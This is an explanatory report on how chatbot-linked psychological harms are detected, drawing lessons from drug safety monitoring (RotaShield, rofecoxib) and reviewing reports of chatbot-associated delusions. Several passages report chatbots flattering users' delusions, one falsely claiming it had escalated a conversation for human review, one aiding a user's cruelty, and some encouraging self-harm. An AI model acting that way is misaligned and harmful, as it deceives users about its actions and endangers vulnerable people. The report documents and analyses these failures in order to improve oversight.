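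The company also had the notes rated in more than 4,000 evaluations, where they scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower score is a concern because an error in a note can affect later conversations. If the software mistakes a song lyric for a confession, the songwriter may get guarded replies for days without knowing why. OpenAI found no meaningful difference in users' preferences between everyday replies written with and without the notes, but a few users with false notes would barely affect that average.

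When safety summaries launched, they covered only suicide, self-harm and harm to others. Delusions and dependence also develop over many conversations, usually more slowly than these risks, so looking at a longer period would help most with them.

### The conversation that nobody caught

Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, spent about three weeks in May 2025 convinced that he and ChatGPT had discovered a new kind of mathematics. ChatGPT also persuaded him that the discovery put the world's technological infrastructure in danger. The conversation took 300 hours and more than a million words. He gave up these beliefs with help from Google's Gemini.

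Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, later obtained the whole conversation and ran on it some of the classifiers that OpenAI and MIT had developed to study emotional wellbeing and made public two months before Brooks's crisis. In a sample of 200 of ChatGPT's messages, more than 85% showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% affirmed that he was special, according to Zeff (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*. Adler told Fortune that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop", as Nolan (2025) reports in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*.

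Adler ran the classifiers on a conversation that he already knew had gone badly, so his result shows that they can detect such a case but not how often they would flag harmless ones. Still, the conversation's length would have made it easier to distinguish from a harmless one. Suppose a classifier flags 10% of messages in ordinary chats and 85% in a spiral like this one. A single flag means little, but over 200 messages the expected totals are 20 and 170. The study by Phang and colleagues also suggests that persistent flags are unusual, since most users rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. A novelist's long collaboration with ChatGPT might still look like a spiral, so a high total justifies having someone look more closely but isn't enough to justify calling a relative.

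Brooks also tried to report the problem himself. ChatGPT falsely told him that it had marked the conversation for human review as a "high-severity incident", but OpenAI confirmed to Adler that the chatbot had no such ability. When Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support staff and described the psychological harm, he got mostly generic replies, including advice on personalization settings. OpenAI told Fortune that the conversations involved an earlier version and that it had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. Improving the model doesn't change how support staff handle such reports, however, and a classifier protects users only if someone is responsible for acting on its results.

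### Finding problems that nobody has defined

A classifier checks only for signs that someone has already described. OpenAI also has a broader method, which Sheahan (2026) describes in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*. Reasoning models search past conversations for points where the user's mood gets worse, assess whether ChatGPT did something to cause it, and group the problems they find. Conversations in which the user's mood got worse were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's Model Spec.

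In one case, ChatGPT repeatedly helped a user who wanted to make a girl cry, suggesting increasingly extreme tactics as the user grew more anxious about getting a response from her. Probably no one had written a test for this. The method also detected known differences between versions, such as GPT-5's tone being less colloquial than GPT-4o's, without anyone specifying what to look for.

Monitoring conversations for drops in the user's mood can miss psychological side effects, because harmful replies often please the user. A company that relied on this method would detect irritation more reliably than flattery. It could reduce the problem by also examining conversations in which the user's excitement rises unusually fast.

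### Who reads the chats

Every estimate of prevalence requires someone to read at least a few private conversations, which many users don't expect. In September, *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported that OpenAI was using hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. Their work is meant to improve the model, including by making it less sycophantic, while a separate small team reviews dangerous chats. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, but it acknowledged that sensitive details can get through.

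Contractors who read ChatGPT conversations can also see a summary of ChatGPT's memories of the user, which sometimes reveals roughly where the person lives, according to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026). Even with the name removed, the details that help a clinician judge whether someone is ill, such as a divorce or a lost job, may also let a neighbor recognize them.

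Later that month, two users filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled people about privacy while outside companies reviewed millions of conversations without users' consent (Law360, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). When Cox asked where OpenAI tells users that people may read their chats, the company didn't answer until after publication, when it pointed to a help page. Anthropic also uses human review, but only for users who have turned on the relevant setting.

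Some critics object to keeping the conversations at all. In Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, Ryan Kriger of the University of Vermont argues that a company that really cared about privacy wouldn't collect so much data. Stored chats can end up where neither the user nor the company intended. In a copyright lawsuit brought by newspapers, a court ordered OpenAI, which resisted, to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

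Monitoring can also drive away the people it is meant to protect. *When the Chat Window Watches Back* reports that nearly half of those who use chatbots for mental health prefer them because they fear being judged by people. If they learn that an employee may read what they write, some will stop mentioning suicide. They would then get less help, yet the company's figures would improve because fewer conversations would mention suicide.

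These are good reasons to limit monitoring, but Brooks's case shows what can happen without it. Estimating how common a problem is requires much less intrusion than intervening does. Reviewers can read a small random sample of chats without names and delete it afterwards. The company needs to identify a person only when a life may be in danger. It should ask separately for permission to train the model on chats, because that serves a different purpose. In every case, it should tell users plainly, before they start typing, that a person may read their words.

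Stronger privacy would make the counting harder. OpenAI has said it plans to encrypt messages so that not even the company can read them, and to use automated systems to detect safety problems. Only serious misuse and critical risks, such as threats to someone's life, might reach a small team of reviewers. Staff could then no longer read a random sample of chats to check the classifier's errors, and would have to rely on chats that users volunteer. Suppose 80% of users agree to share and 0.06% of them show signs of psychosis, compared with 0.11% of those who refuse, some of whom believe that somebody is watching them. The company would report 0.06% when the true figure was 0.07%. That error is tolerable, but the company couldn't measure it, and it would grow if an update made more people suspicious.

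## How drug regulators find rare side effects

Pharmacovigilance is the detection and assessment of the harmful effects of medicines, especially after they go on the market. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does most of this work, and it monitors vaccines with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The European Medicines Agency (EMA) coordinates the work in the European Union. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden maintains VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database of suspected side effects reported from more than 100 countries.

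### Why approval is provisional

Regulators approve most new drugs based on trials with at most a few thousand people. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has a 74% chance of including no cases, yet the drug will cause about 100 cases among its first million users.

Slow harms are even harder to find in advance. For drugs that people take for years, regulators follow an international guideline, which the FDA published as *The Extent of Population Exposure Required to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995). According to the EMA's version, 300 to 600 patients are usually enough to study effects over the medium term, and 100 are usually enough for a full year. If none of those 100 has a particular reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, by the rule of three. Trials also tend to leave out pregnant women, frail people and patients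 who take several other medicines.

Regulators therefore learn about many risks after approval. Medical Xpress (2017) summarized a study of the 222 new drugs and biological products, such as antibodies, that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 32% of them had a new safety problem. The FDA issued 61 boxed warnings, the most prominent kind on a US label, and 59 public safety communications. Three products left the market. The median time from approval to a product's first such event was 4.2 years. Approval means that a drug's benefits seem to outweigh the risks known at the time.

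### Reports from doctors, patients and companies

An adverse event is a harm that follows exposure to a product, whether or not the product caused it. Anyone can report one to the FDA, including patients and their lawyers. Specialists call these reports spontaneous because they depend on somebody deciding to send one. Manufacturers have to pass on the reports they receive, some within 15 days. Until March 2026 the FDA processed about 6 million reports a year, on products from vaccines to pet food, in seven databases. It has since been merging the databases into one.

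A useful report gives the patient's age and other illnesses, the drug and dose, any other medicines, the date the symptoms began and what happened after the patient stopped taking the drug. Many reports leave out half of these details. The FDA warns that its database contains duplicate reports, that nobody has medically confirmed them, and that they can't show how often a reaction occurs.

Most harms never reach a regulator. *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites a review of 37 studies from 12 countries in which the median rate of under-reporting was 94%. Even severe reactions often go unreported. Over six years, Canada had 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which large areas of skin detach. Only 4% of them reached the national reporting program, according to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*.

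The rate of under-reporting differs between drugs and changes over time, especially after publicity, so staff can't assume it is always 94% and multiply the number of reports by 17. The painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, is an extreme case. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* (Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues, 2018) counted 2,422 VigiBase reports of heart attacks in people taking it. About 93% of these heart attacks happened before the manufacturer withdrew the drug in 2004, but people reported them only after the risk became public. After a worrying trial in 2000, US doctors sent in about as many reports on rofecoxib as before, while lawyers sent in many more, according to *Reverse translation of adverse event reports paves the way*.

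Spontaneous reports work best for an illness that is normally very rare and begins soon after someone takes the drug, because a doctor who sees such a case is likely to wonder whether the drug caused it. The FDA considers them less useful for common illnesses, for the worsening of a disease the patient already had, and for events that could be symptoms of the disease the drug treats.

### Disproportionality: comparing reports with other reports

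Staff can't read millions of reports one by one, so software looks for drugs with an unusually large share of reports about one kind of harm. This method is called disproportionality analysis. In a hypothetical example, a database contains 1,000 reports, and 200 of them are about drug A.

| | Reports of fainting | Reports of other harms | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | a = 40 | b = 160 | 200 |
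| All other drugs | c = 60 | d = 740 | 800 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares the share of reports that mention fainting:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)] = (40 / 200) / (60 / 800) = 2.67

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares the odds, meaning reports of fainting divided by reports of everything else:

ROR = (a / b) / (c / d) = (40 × 740) / (160 × 60) = 3.08

The 95% confidence interval for the ROR depends on the size of all four numbers:

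exp[ln 3.08 ± 1.96 × √(1/40 + 1/160 + 1/60 + 1/740)] = 2.0 to 4.8

*Time to onset in statistical signal detection revisited* counted an ROR as significant if the lower end of this interval was above 1. A common rule for the PRR, which *Real-world study of adverse events associated with sodium zirconium cyclosilicate* applies, requires at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-square of at least 4. Chi-square measures how far the counts depart from what chance would produce. For Drug A it is about 28, and the drug passes both tests.

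This makes fainting a safety signal for drug A. A safety signal is information that suggests a possible link between a product and a harm, and is strong enough to investigate but isn't proof. The patient's illness or another medicine could also be the cause, as EMA's *Signal management* points out.

Neither ratio measures risk, because the table doesn't include the number of people who took each drug. If 400,000 people took drug A, one in 10,000 reported fainting. Fainting might make up only 5 of drug B's 100 reports, a smaller share than for the other drugs in the table. But if 10,000 people took drug B, one in 2,000 reported fainting, five times the rate for drug A.

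The ratios also change when reporting changes. Suppose a newspaper article about drug A prompts people to report 40 old cases of fainting. Fainting now accounts for 80 of the drug's 240 reports, and its PRR rises to 4.4, although nobody else has fainted. If the article had instead prompted 200 reports of nausea, the PRR for fainting would have fallen to 1.3, below the usual threshold.

Software that checks thousands of drugs against thousands of harms will produce many false signals, so some regulators use statistical methods that pull ratios based on few reports toward 1. This may hide a real danger when there are only one or two reports. To avoid missing such dangers, the EMA keeps a list of serious conditions that medicines often cause, and its staff review every report of one, regardless of the statistics.

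### Searching health records

In active surveillance, researchers look for harms instead of waiting for reports. They use medical records that link each person's prescriptions or vaccinations to later diagnoses. Doctors who treat a heart attack will record it whether or not they suspect a drug caused it. The records also cover people who took the drug and stayed well, so researchers can calculate how often the harm occurs.

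The CDC started one of the earliest such systems, the Vaccine Safety Datalink, with four American health care organizations in 1990. According to *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, the Datalink grew to cover more than nine million people at a time. The FDA's Sentinel system, which dates from 2008, held data on 178 million people by 2016. When staff repeat a comparison as new data arrive, they need a sequential test to avoid false alarms.

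Health records have other weaknesses. They omit anyone who doesn't see a doctor, and Patadia and colleagues estimate that data can take six months to a year to reach researchers. Patients who take a drug also differ from those who don't. People on a heart medicine have more heart attacks than average because doctors prescribe it to people with heart disease. A doctor may also prescribe a painkiller for the first symptoms of an undiagnosed illness, which makes the painkiller look like the cause of the illness.

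### Comparing patients with themselves

One way around such differences is to study only people who suffered the harm and compare each person with themselves at another time. Suppose a woman had a heart attack at the end of June. Researchers would check whether she was taking the drug from April to June and whether she was taking it in earlier periods of the same length. If more patients were taking the drug just before their heart attack than in the earlier periods, the drug may be a cause. Genes, sex and a long smoking habit can't explain the difference, since they were the same throughout.

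*Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) tested this method, called a case-crossover design, on British records. The study included 3,218 rofecoxib users who had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure between 1999 and 2004. The patients had been on the drug in 42% of the three-month periods just before the event, compared with 29% of the earlier periods. After adjusting for age, the researchers estimated that rofecoxib raised the risk of these events by 83%.

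The researchers also compared the patients with similar rofecoxib users who had no such event. This more traditional method put the increase at only 18%. It would have needed three years of data after the drug's launch to show a significant effect, compared with two for the case-crossover method.

The case-crossover estimate of a nearly fourfold risk after two years is probably too high. Prescriptions of a new drug usually rise after its launch, so people are more likely to be taking it in any later period, whether or not it harms them. Moslemzadeh and colleagues acknowledge this bias. The design also works best for sudden events in people who take a drug on and off, and poorly for illnesses that develop slowly in people who take it every day.

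### Did the drug cause this patient's illness?

Experts also assess individual reports. Suppose a man starts a new blood pressure drug and develops a dry cough two weeks later. The timing is plausible, and he has no cold or lung disease that would explain the cough. He stops taking the drug, and the cough goes away within a month. When he starts taking it again, the cough comes back. Each of these facts makes coincidence less likely. The cough's return is the strongest evidence because the coincidence would have to happen twice.

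The Uppsala Monitoring Centre has a standard scale for judging whether a drug caused a patient's harm. A case is "possible" if the timing is reasonable but a disease or another drug could also explain the harm. It is "probable" if other explanations are unlikely and the patient recovered in a plausible way after stopping the drug. It is "certain" only if the evidence is stronger still, which may include the harm returning when the patient resumes the drug.

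These checks have limits. Many illnesses come and go whether or not the patient takes a drug. Stopping a drug doesn't reverse a heart attack, a vaccine can't be removed from the body once given, and no doctor should restart a drug to see whether it causes liver failure again.

For common illnesses, an individual assessment may never get beyond "possible". If a drug multiplies the risk of a harm by RR, the share of users' cases that wouldn't have happened without it is roughly:

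(RR − 1) / RR

If a painkiller doubles the risk of a heart attack, half of the heart attacks among its users would have happened anyway, and no examination can show which half. If it raises the risk 30-fold, it accounts for 97% of cases, so a doctor who blames the drug will nearly always be right.

### RotaShield: suspended in less than a year

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhea in young children. RotaShield, a vaccine against the virus, caused intussusception in some infants. In this condition, one part of the bowel folds into another and causes a blockage, which can require surgery and can be fatal if untreated.

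Trials of several similar vaccines had given a hint of the problem, with intussusception in five of 10,054 vaccinated infants, compared with one of 4,633 given a placebo. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but regulators prepared in case it was real. The manufacturer, Wyeth, listed intussusception on the label, and the FDA made it fund a follow-up study at Kaiser Permanente in Northern California as a condition of the license. A separate search term for intussusception was also added to VAERS, the database for vaccine reports, according to *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*.

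The dates below come mainly from CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 31, 1998 | The FDA licenses RotaShield. |
| December 1998 to June 2, 1999 | VAERS receives 10 reports of intussusception after RotaShield. It had received four for all other vaccines in the previous eight years. |
| June 17, 1999 | The CDC alerts its vaccine advisory committee. |
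| Early July 1999 | The number of reports reaches 15. |
| July 16, 1999 | The CDC recommends suspending vaccination. |
| October 1999 | The committee withdraws its recommendation, and Wyeth takes RotaShield off the market. |

The number of reports alone didn't prove much. Infants had received about 1.5 million doses, and in New York intussusception had put 51 infants per 100,000 in hospital each year before the vaccine existed. Even a harmless vaccine would have had this many cases in the week after a dose:

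1,500,000 × (7 / 365) × (51 / 100,000) = 14.7

CDC's July 1999 notice, *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, gave the expected number of cases as 14 to 16 and listed 11 reported cases that matched this definition. But doctors don't report every case. If they had reported half, the true number would have been 22.

The timing was more suspicious, because 12 of the 15 infants fell ill within a week of a dose, 11 of them on the third, fourth or fifth day. Doctors are more likely to report an illness that closely follows a vaccination, which would produce some clustering, but that wouldn't easily explain why none of the reported illnesses began on the first or second day.

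The CDC then looked at the Kaiser study, in which the rate of intussusception in the week after vaccination was 314 per 100,000 infants per year, compared with 45 among infants who had never had the vaccine. After adjusting for age, the researchers estimated that the risk was 5.7 times higher, but with so few cases the confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 50. Early data from Minnesota gave a similar rate, 292. The CDC said at the time that the evidence was not conclusive, but three separate sources suggested a higher risk after vaccination.

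Postponing vaccinations until November also carried little risk, because the next rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country. The CDC could expect better data before many children needed protection. It paused the vaccine on much weaker evidence than it would have needed to abandon it.

Two studies with better data confirmed the suspicion. In a study of 429 infants with intussusception and 1,763 without, the risk was 37 times higher than normal three to seven days after the first dose. In the second study, of 463,277 children, it was 30 times higher. The CDC estimated that the vaccine caused one extra case for every 5,000 to 11,000 vaccinated infants.

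Whether that risk was acceptable depended on how dangerous rotavirus was without the vaccine. According to CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, the committee withdrew its recommendation partly because rehydration by mouth was thought to prevent most severe complications of rotavirus in the United States, where the virus killed 20 to 40 children a year. Worldwide it killed about 600,000, and a country with many of those deaths might reasonably have kept the vaccine.

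Manufacturers tested two later rotavirus vaccines in trials large enough to rule out a risk as large as RotaShield's. *Childhood Intussusception* reports that studies after licensing still found one or two extra cases of intussusception per 100,000 infants in some countries.

### Rofecoxib: more than five years on the market

Rofecoxib went on sale in May 1999 for arthritis and other pain, and more than 80 million people eventually took it. In June 2000 the FDA received the results of a large trial that compared rofecoxib with naproxen, an older painkiller. About 0.5% of the patients on rofecoxib had a heart attack, against 0.1% of those on naproxen.

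The usual explanation at the time was that naproxen protected the heart, as aspirin, a related drug, does. But *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (2004), which pooled observational studies, estimated that naproxen reduced the risk of heart attack by only 14%. If rofecoxib had been harmless, patients taking it would then have had about 1.16 times as many heart attacks as those on naproxen (1 / 0.86), not five times as many.

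The same researchers pooled the randomized trials year by year. By the end of 2000, the trials covered 20,742 patients and 52 heart attacks, and the risk of a heart attack was 2.3 times as high with rofecoxib, with a confidence interval from 1.22 to 4.33. The increase was similar whether the comparison group took naproxen, another painkiller or a placebo. They concluded that the drug should have been taken off the market years earlier.

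A later analysis only partly supports them. HealthDay reported that in placebo-controlled trials completed by December 2000, rofecoxib roughly doubled the combined rate of deaths and events involving blood clots, such as heart attacks. As more trials finished, the estimated increase fell to 35% by June 2001 and was 43% in September 2004. Someone reviewing the data in 2001 would have had good reason to worry about the risk, but might have disputed its size.

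In April 2002 rofecoxib's label gained a warning about heart attacks and strokes. The manufacturer, Merck, withdrew the drug in September 2004, after results arrived from a three-year trial of whether it prevented growths in the bowel. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues reported in *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib in a colorectal adenoma chemoprevention trial* that 46 of 1,287 patients on rofecoxib had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 of 1,299 on a placebo. After adjusting for how long patients were in the trial, the risk was 1.92 times as high on rofecoxib.

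The number of people harmed is uncertain. Moslemzadeh and colleagues mention a possible 1.3 million additional heart attacks, strokes and similar events. This figure comes from applying the trial's excess of 16 per 1,000 patients to all 80 million users. Patients in that trial took the drug daily for up to three years, but many other people took it briefly for pain, so the true number was probably lower.

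Health records might have revealed rofecoxib's heart attack risk sooner. Patadia and colleagues looked back through European databases covering 30 million people and found that the risk appeared 4.5 times higher by the third quarter of 2000. In VigiBase, the statistical signal appeared only at the end of 2004, after the drug's withdrawal. *The Tell-Tale Heart* found that heart attack admissions at two Boston hospitals reached an unusually high level eight months after rofecoxib's launch and returned to normal within a month of its withdrawal.

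These studies make the task look easier than it was, because the researchers already knew which drug and harm to look for. In 2000, they would have had to pick this pair out of thousands. The European analysis didn't adjust for differences between rofecoxib users and other people. Patadia and colleagues searched VigiBase for "acute" and "silent" heart attacks but don't list the plain term "myocardial infarction", so they may have missed early reports. American doctors were already reporting heart attacks and strokes in rofecoxib users soon after the launch.

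### Why one took months and the other years

| | RotaShield | Rofecoxib |
|---|---|---|
| How common the harm is anyway | About 1 infant in 2,000 to 3,000 in the first year of life | Common among older people, who often have arthritis |
| How much the product raised the risk | 20 to 30 times in the two weeks after the first dose | About twofold in the trial that led to its withdrawal |
| When the harm appeared | Mostly within a week | After months of use, though the studies disagree |
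| Preparation before approval | Label warning, search term and a required study | No comparable plan for heart attacks |
| Cost of pausing | Small, because the rotavirus season was months away | Patients would lose a popular painkiller, and Merck its sales |

Spontaneous reports worked for the vaccine RotaShield and failed for the painkiller rofecoxib, largely because RotaShield's side effect was easier to connect to the drug. A pediatrician who sees a rare bowel blockage five days after a vaccination will probably think of the vaccine. When a 74-year-old patient has a heart attack after a year on a painkiller, the doctor has many likelier explanations.

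It doesn't explain the whole delay, however, because the worrying trial result was available a year after rofecoxib's launch. That result came from a randomized trial, so regulators and Merck had better evidence than the CDC had when it suspended RotaShield. The CDC paused the vaccine because of an uncertain result and ordered studies to settle the question within months. A reassuring explanation of the rofecoxib result stood for years, although anyone could have tested it by pooling the existing trials.

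### From a signal to a decision

Few signals lead to a withdrawal. The FDA publishes a list of possible new risks every quarter, and stresses in FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* that appearing on it doesn't mean the drug causes the harm or that patients should stop taking it. After investigating, regulators can choose among several responses:

- **No action.** The evidence doesn't support a link, or the risk was already on the label.
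- **More information.** Staff keep watching, search other databases or require the company to carry out a safety study.
- **A label change.** The company adds the risk, a warning or advice about who shouldn't take the drug.
- **Restricted use.** In the United States, the FDA can impose a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS). For thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, this has included certified prescribers and regular pregnancy tests.
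- **Suspension or withdrawal.** Patients can no longer get the drug, either for the time being or permanently.

In the EU, a committee of the European Medicines Agency assesses signals of possible side effects, recommends what to do, and can call for urgent safety restrictions. A label change is the easiest response to defend, because it leaves the choice to doctors and patients. But it helps only if they read the warning and act on it. Rofecoxib stayed on sale for more than two years after its label changed.

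Regulators now plan a response before a signal appears. A company applying to sell a new medicine in the EU has to include a risk management plan in its application. The plan lists the known and suspected risks, and what nobody has studied yet, such as use in pregnancy. For each, the company explains how it will collect more evidence and limit the harm in the meantime. It updates the plan as it learns more.

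Regulators had the essentials of such a plan in place for RotaShield in 1998. They had named a suspected harm, told doctors to look for it and made the manufacturer pay for a study, so when the tenth report arrived, the CDC knew what to compare it with and whom to ask. A similar plan for a chatbot would also need to record which version each person was using, since a company may replace the model several times before the first report arrives.

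## Collecting reports of harm from outside the company

A chatbot company can search its users' conversations, but it rarely learns when a user has lost a job or gone into hospital. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* that nobody can monitor psychological harm directly from chats, because it may develop over many conversations and depends heavily on the user's circumstances. The team, from Microsoft, therefore built software that checks a chatbot's replies for eight risky behaviors. Somebody still has to ask users, families and doctors whether such replies hurt anyone.

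Regulators collect reports of harm from medicines, but a support group, a few hospitals and some journalists have so far done much of this work for chatbots.

### The Human Line Project's 185 accounts

The Human Line Project, a support group based in Montreal, put a form on its website for people who believed a chatbot had harmed them or someone they knew. It received 237 responses between August 2025 and February 2026 and passed them, without names, to King's College London. For *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (2026), Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues removed duplicates and responses with too little detail, which left 95 accounts from users and 90 from relatives, partners and friends.

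Two raters with clinical experience read each account, and another settled disagreements. The raters found delusional beliefs in 102 of the 185 accounts (55%), often grandiose ideas or a conviction that the chatbot was conscious. The chatbot had validated the beliefs in 50 of these accounts. Thirty-nine people had gone into hospital, 31 had lost a job, and four of the second-hand accounts described a death by suicide.

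The raters agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.52) about who was delusional, so another team might have counted noticeably more or fewer than 102. The accounts were often short and did not always make clear how firmly the person held a belief.

Chatbots may also have validated more than the recorded half of the delusions, because the form for relatives and friends had no question about what the chatbot had written, and many of them may not have known. Morrin and colleagues report a previous psychiatric diagnosis in 32% of all accounts, but this figure is misleading because the same form had no question about diagnoses. Among people who wrote about themselves, it was 55%.

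The researchers call their results "preliminary signal detection". The accounts show what kinds of harm people report, but not how common those harms are or whether chatbots cause them.

### What psychiatric records contain

Hospital records include people who have never heard of a support group. Researchers at Aarhus University searched the notes of nearly 54,000 patients who had received psychiatric care in one Danish region between September 2022 and June 2025 (Petrova, 2026, *AI and mental health*). They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings, and found 181 notes about 126 patients.

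Two researchers read the notes and identified 38 patients whose chatbot use might have harmed them. Eleven had delusions, six had suicidal thoughts or had harmed themselves, and five had an eating disorder. Another 32 patients seemed to use chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in the United States. Of 215,712 patients who received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026, 28 had psychosis that the researchers linked to chatbot use. It was a first episode for 61% of them. In 64% of cases the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms, and it rarely seemed to have set off new ones.

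The two searches give similar rates for delusions or psychosis, about 20 per 100,000 patients in Denmark and 13 at Vanderbilt. But both depend on what staff wrote down, and the Danish staff did not routinely ask about chatbots. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the Danish study, calls its cases "the tip of the iceberg", and there probably are many unrecorded cases. Still, the notes don't prove that a chatbot made the 38 patients worse, so the number of people harmed could be lower than 38.

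### Journalists' counts and donated chat logs

The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Reporters can interview families and ask for documents, neither of which is possible with an anonymous form. But they are more likely to hear about dramatic cases and to publish them.

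*Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) collected 71 news articles, which described only 36 separate cases. Of the 61 articles with enough detail about the outcome, 35 concerned a suicide and only one relied on medical or police documents. Suicide thus features in 57% of those articles but only 2% of the Human Line Project accounts, and neither figure measures how often such a crisis ends in death.

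Chat logs are better evidence of what a chatbot wrote. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages donated by 19 people who reported psychological harm, or by their families. The chatbot presented itself as sentient in 21% of its messages. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, it discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of cases, and encouraged or enabled self-harm in 10%.

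Moore and colleagues left out logs without signs of delusions and had no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well, so the study can't show whether such replies are more common in conversations that end badly. Some of the logs came through the Human Line Project and others from people who had featured in news stories. The same person could therefore appear in several of these sources and be counted more than once if the totals were added together.

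### Why did so many cases begin in mid-2025?

Of the 185 Human Line Project accounts, 86 give the month the harm began, and most of these fall between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that in April ChatGPT received both the sycophantic GPT-4o update and a memory feature that drew on earlier chats, but they add that the pattern may simply reflect growing use. Press coverage was also increasing. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) cites articles about such cases from Rolling Stone in May and the New York Times in June and August.

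The form alone could also have produced the cluster. Suppose that in every month of the year, 100 people develop a delusion while using a chatbot. Of each 100, 12 eventually fill in the form: one after one month, two after two, three after three, three after four, two after five and one after six. The form is open from August to January.

| Onset in 2025 | New cases | Cases that reach the form |
|---|---|---|
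| January to March | 300 | 4 |
| April to June | 300 | 26 |
| July to September | 300 | 32 |
| October to December | 300 | 10 |

In this example, 81% of the reported cases began between April and September, although the true rate of new cases never changed. People whose trouble started in January had moved on before the form existed, and many of those who fell ill in December hadn't yet written in when collection ended. The delays are invented but plausible, since the median length of symptoms was four months in the accounts that gave one. Chung and colleagues found a similar cluster when they searched for news coverage since November 2022. All 71 articles they found date from September 2025 to January 2026, perhaps because search engines favor recent news.

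This doesn't clear the GPT-4o update. HH, the version that OpenAI withdrew, was in general use for only a few days, so it is unlikely to explain six months of cases. GG, the less extreme but still sycophantic version that replaced it, is a better candidate because it stayed in use for much longer. Separating the explanations would take data that outsiders don't have:

| Explanation | What it predicts | Data that would test it |
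|---|---|---|
| A sycophantic version | More cases per user with that version than with other models in the same weeks | The version each affected person used, and onset dates for users of other companies' chatbots |
| Memory across chats | More cases among people who had the feature, whatever their version | The date each account received it, and whether the user switched it off |
| Growing use | Cases rise in line with users and hours, and don't fall after September | Monthly cases per million users, grouped by hours of use |
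| Press coverage | Reports jump after an article, including reports of old cases | The date of each report and how the person heard of the form |
| The form's opening dates | Onsets peak shortly before or during collection in any year | A form that stays open for several years |

Hospital records could help, because they can include patients who don't know that a reporting form exists. The Danish data end in June 2025, too early to show whether cases rose and then fell. At Vanderbilt, 24 of the 28 cases came after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. That period makes up 57% of the time studied, so an even spread would have put 16 cases there. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but ChatGPT's popularity and doctors' awareness of the problem both grew over the same years, which could also explain it.

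### Doubts about cause and diagnosis

Many people would become psychotic while using a chatbot even if chatbots were harmless. Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* cites data showing that 22% of Americans aged 18 to 21 use AI for mental health advice, and these are the peak years for psychosis to begin. Suppose 20 in 100,000 people have a first psychotic episode each year. Among ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, that makes:

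1,200,000,000 × 20 / 100,000 = 240,000 a year

This is about 1,300 times the number of accounts in the Human Line Project study, so coincidence could easily explain that many. As with RotaShield, the number of reports is weak evidence by itself. But timing is less informative for chatbots than it was for RotaShield, because people use chatbots for months before anything goes wrong.

A delusion about a chatbot doesn't prove the chatbot caused it. People have long built new technology into their delusions; Moore and colleagues cite a paper from 1919 about patients who believed a machine was influencing them. According to *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, a preprint of the Vanderbilt study, 28 other patients had delusions about AI but no evidence of chatbot use in their records.

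Au Yeung and colleagues set out the case against recognizing "AI psychosis" as a separate disorder. Existing diagnoses, such as acute and transient psychotic disorder, may already fit patients given this label, with chatbot use as one source of stress among others. The label implies a cause that nobody has established. People also apply it to mania and emotional dependence, which need different treatment. Once the label is well known, patients may interpret their experiences through it. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, also concludes that the evidence can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

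Some individual cases are hard to dismiss, though. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a student in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. Over eight weeks of intense ChatGPT use, he became convinced that he had found a way to predict the stock market and protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT consistently supported this belief. Doctors found no physical illness or drug use, and seven months after leaving hospital he was well and working full-time.

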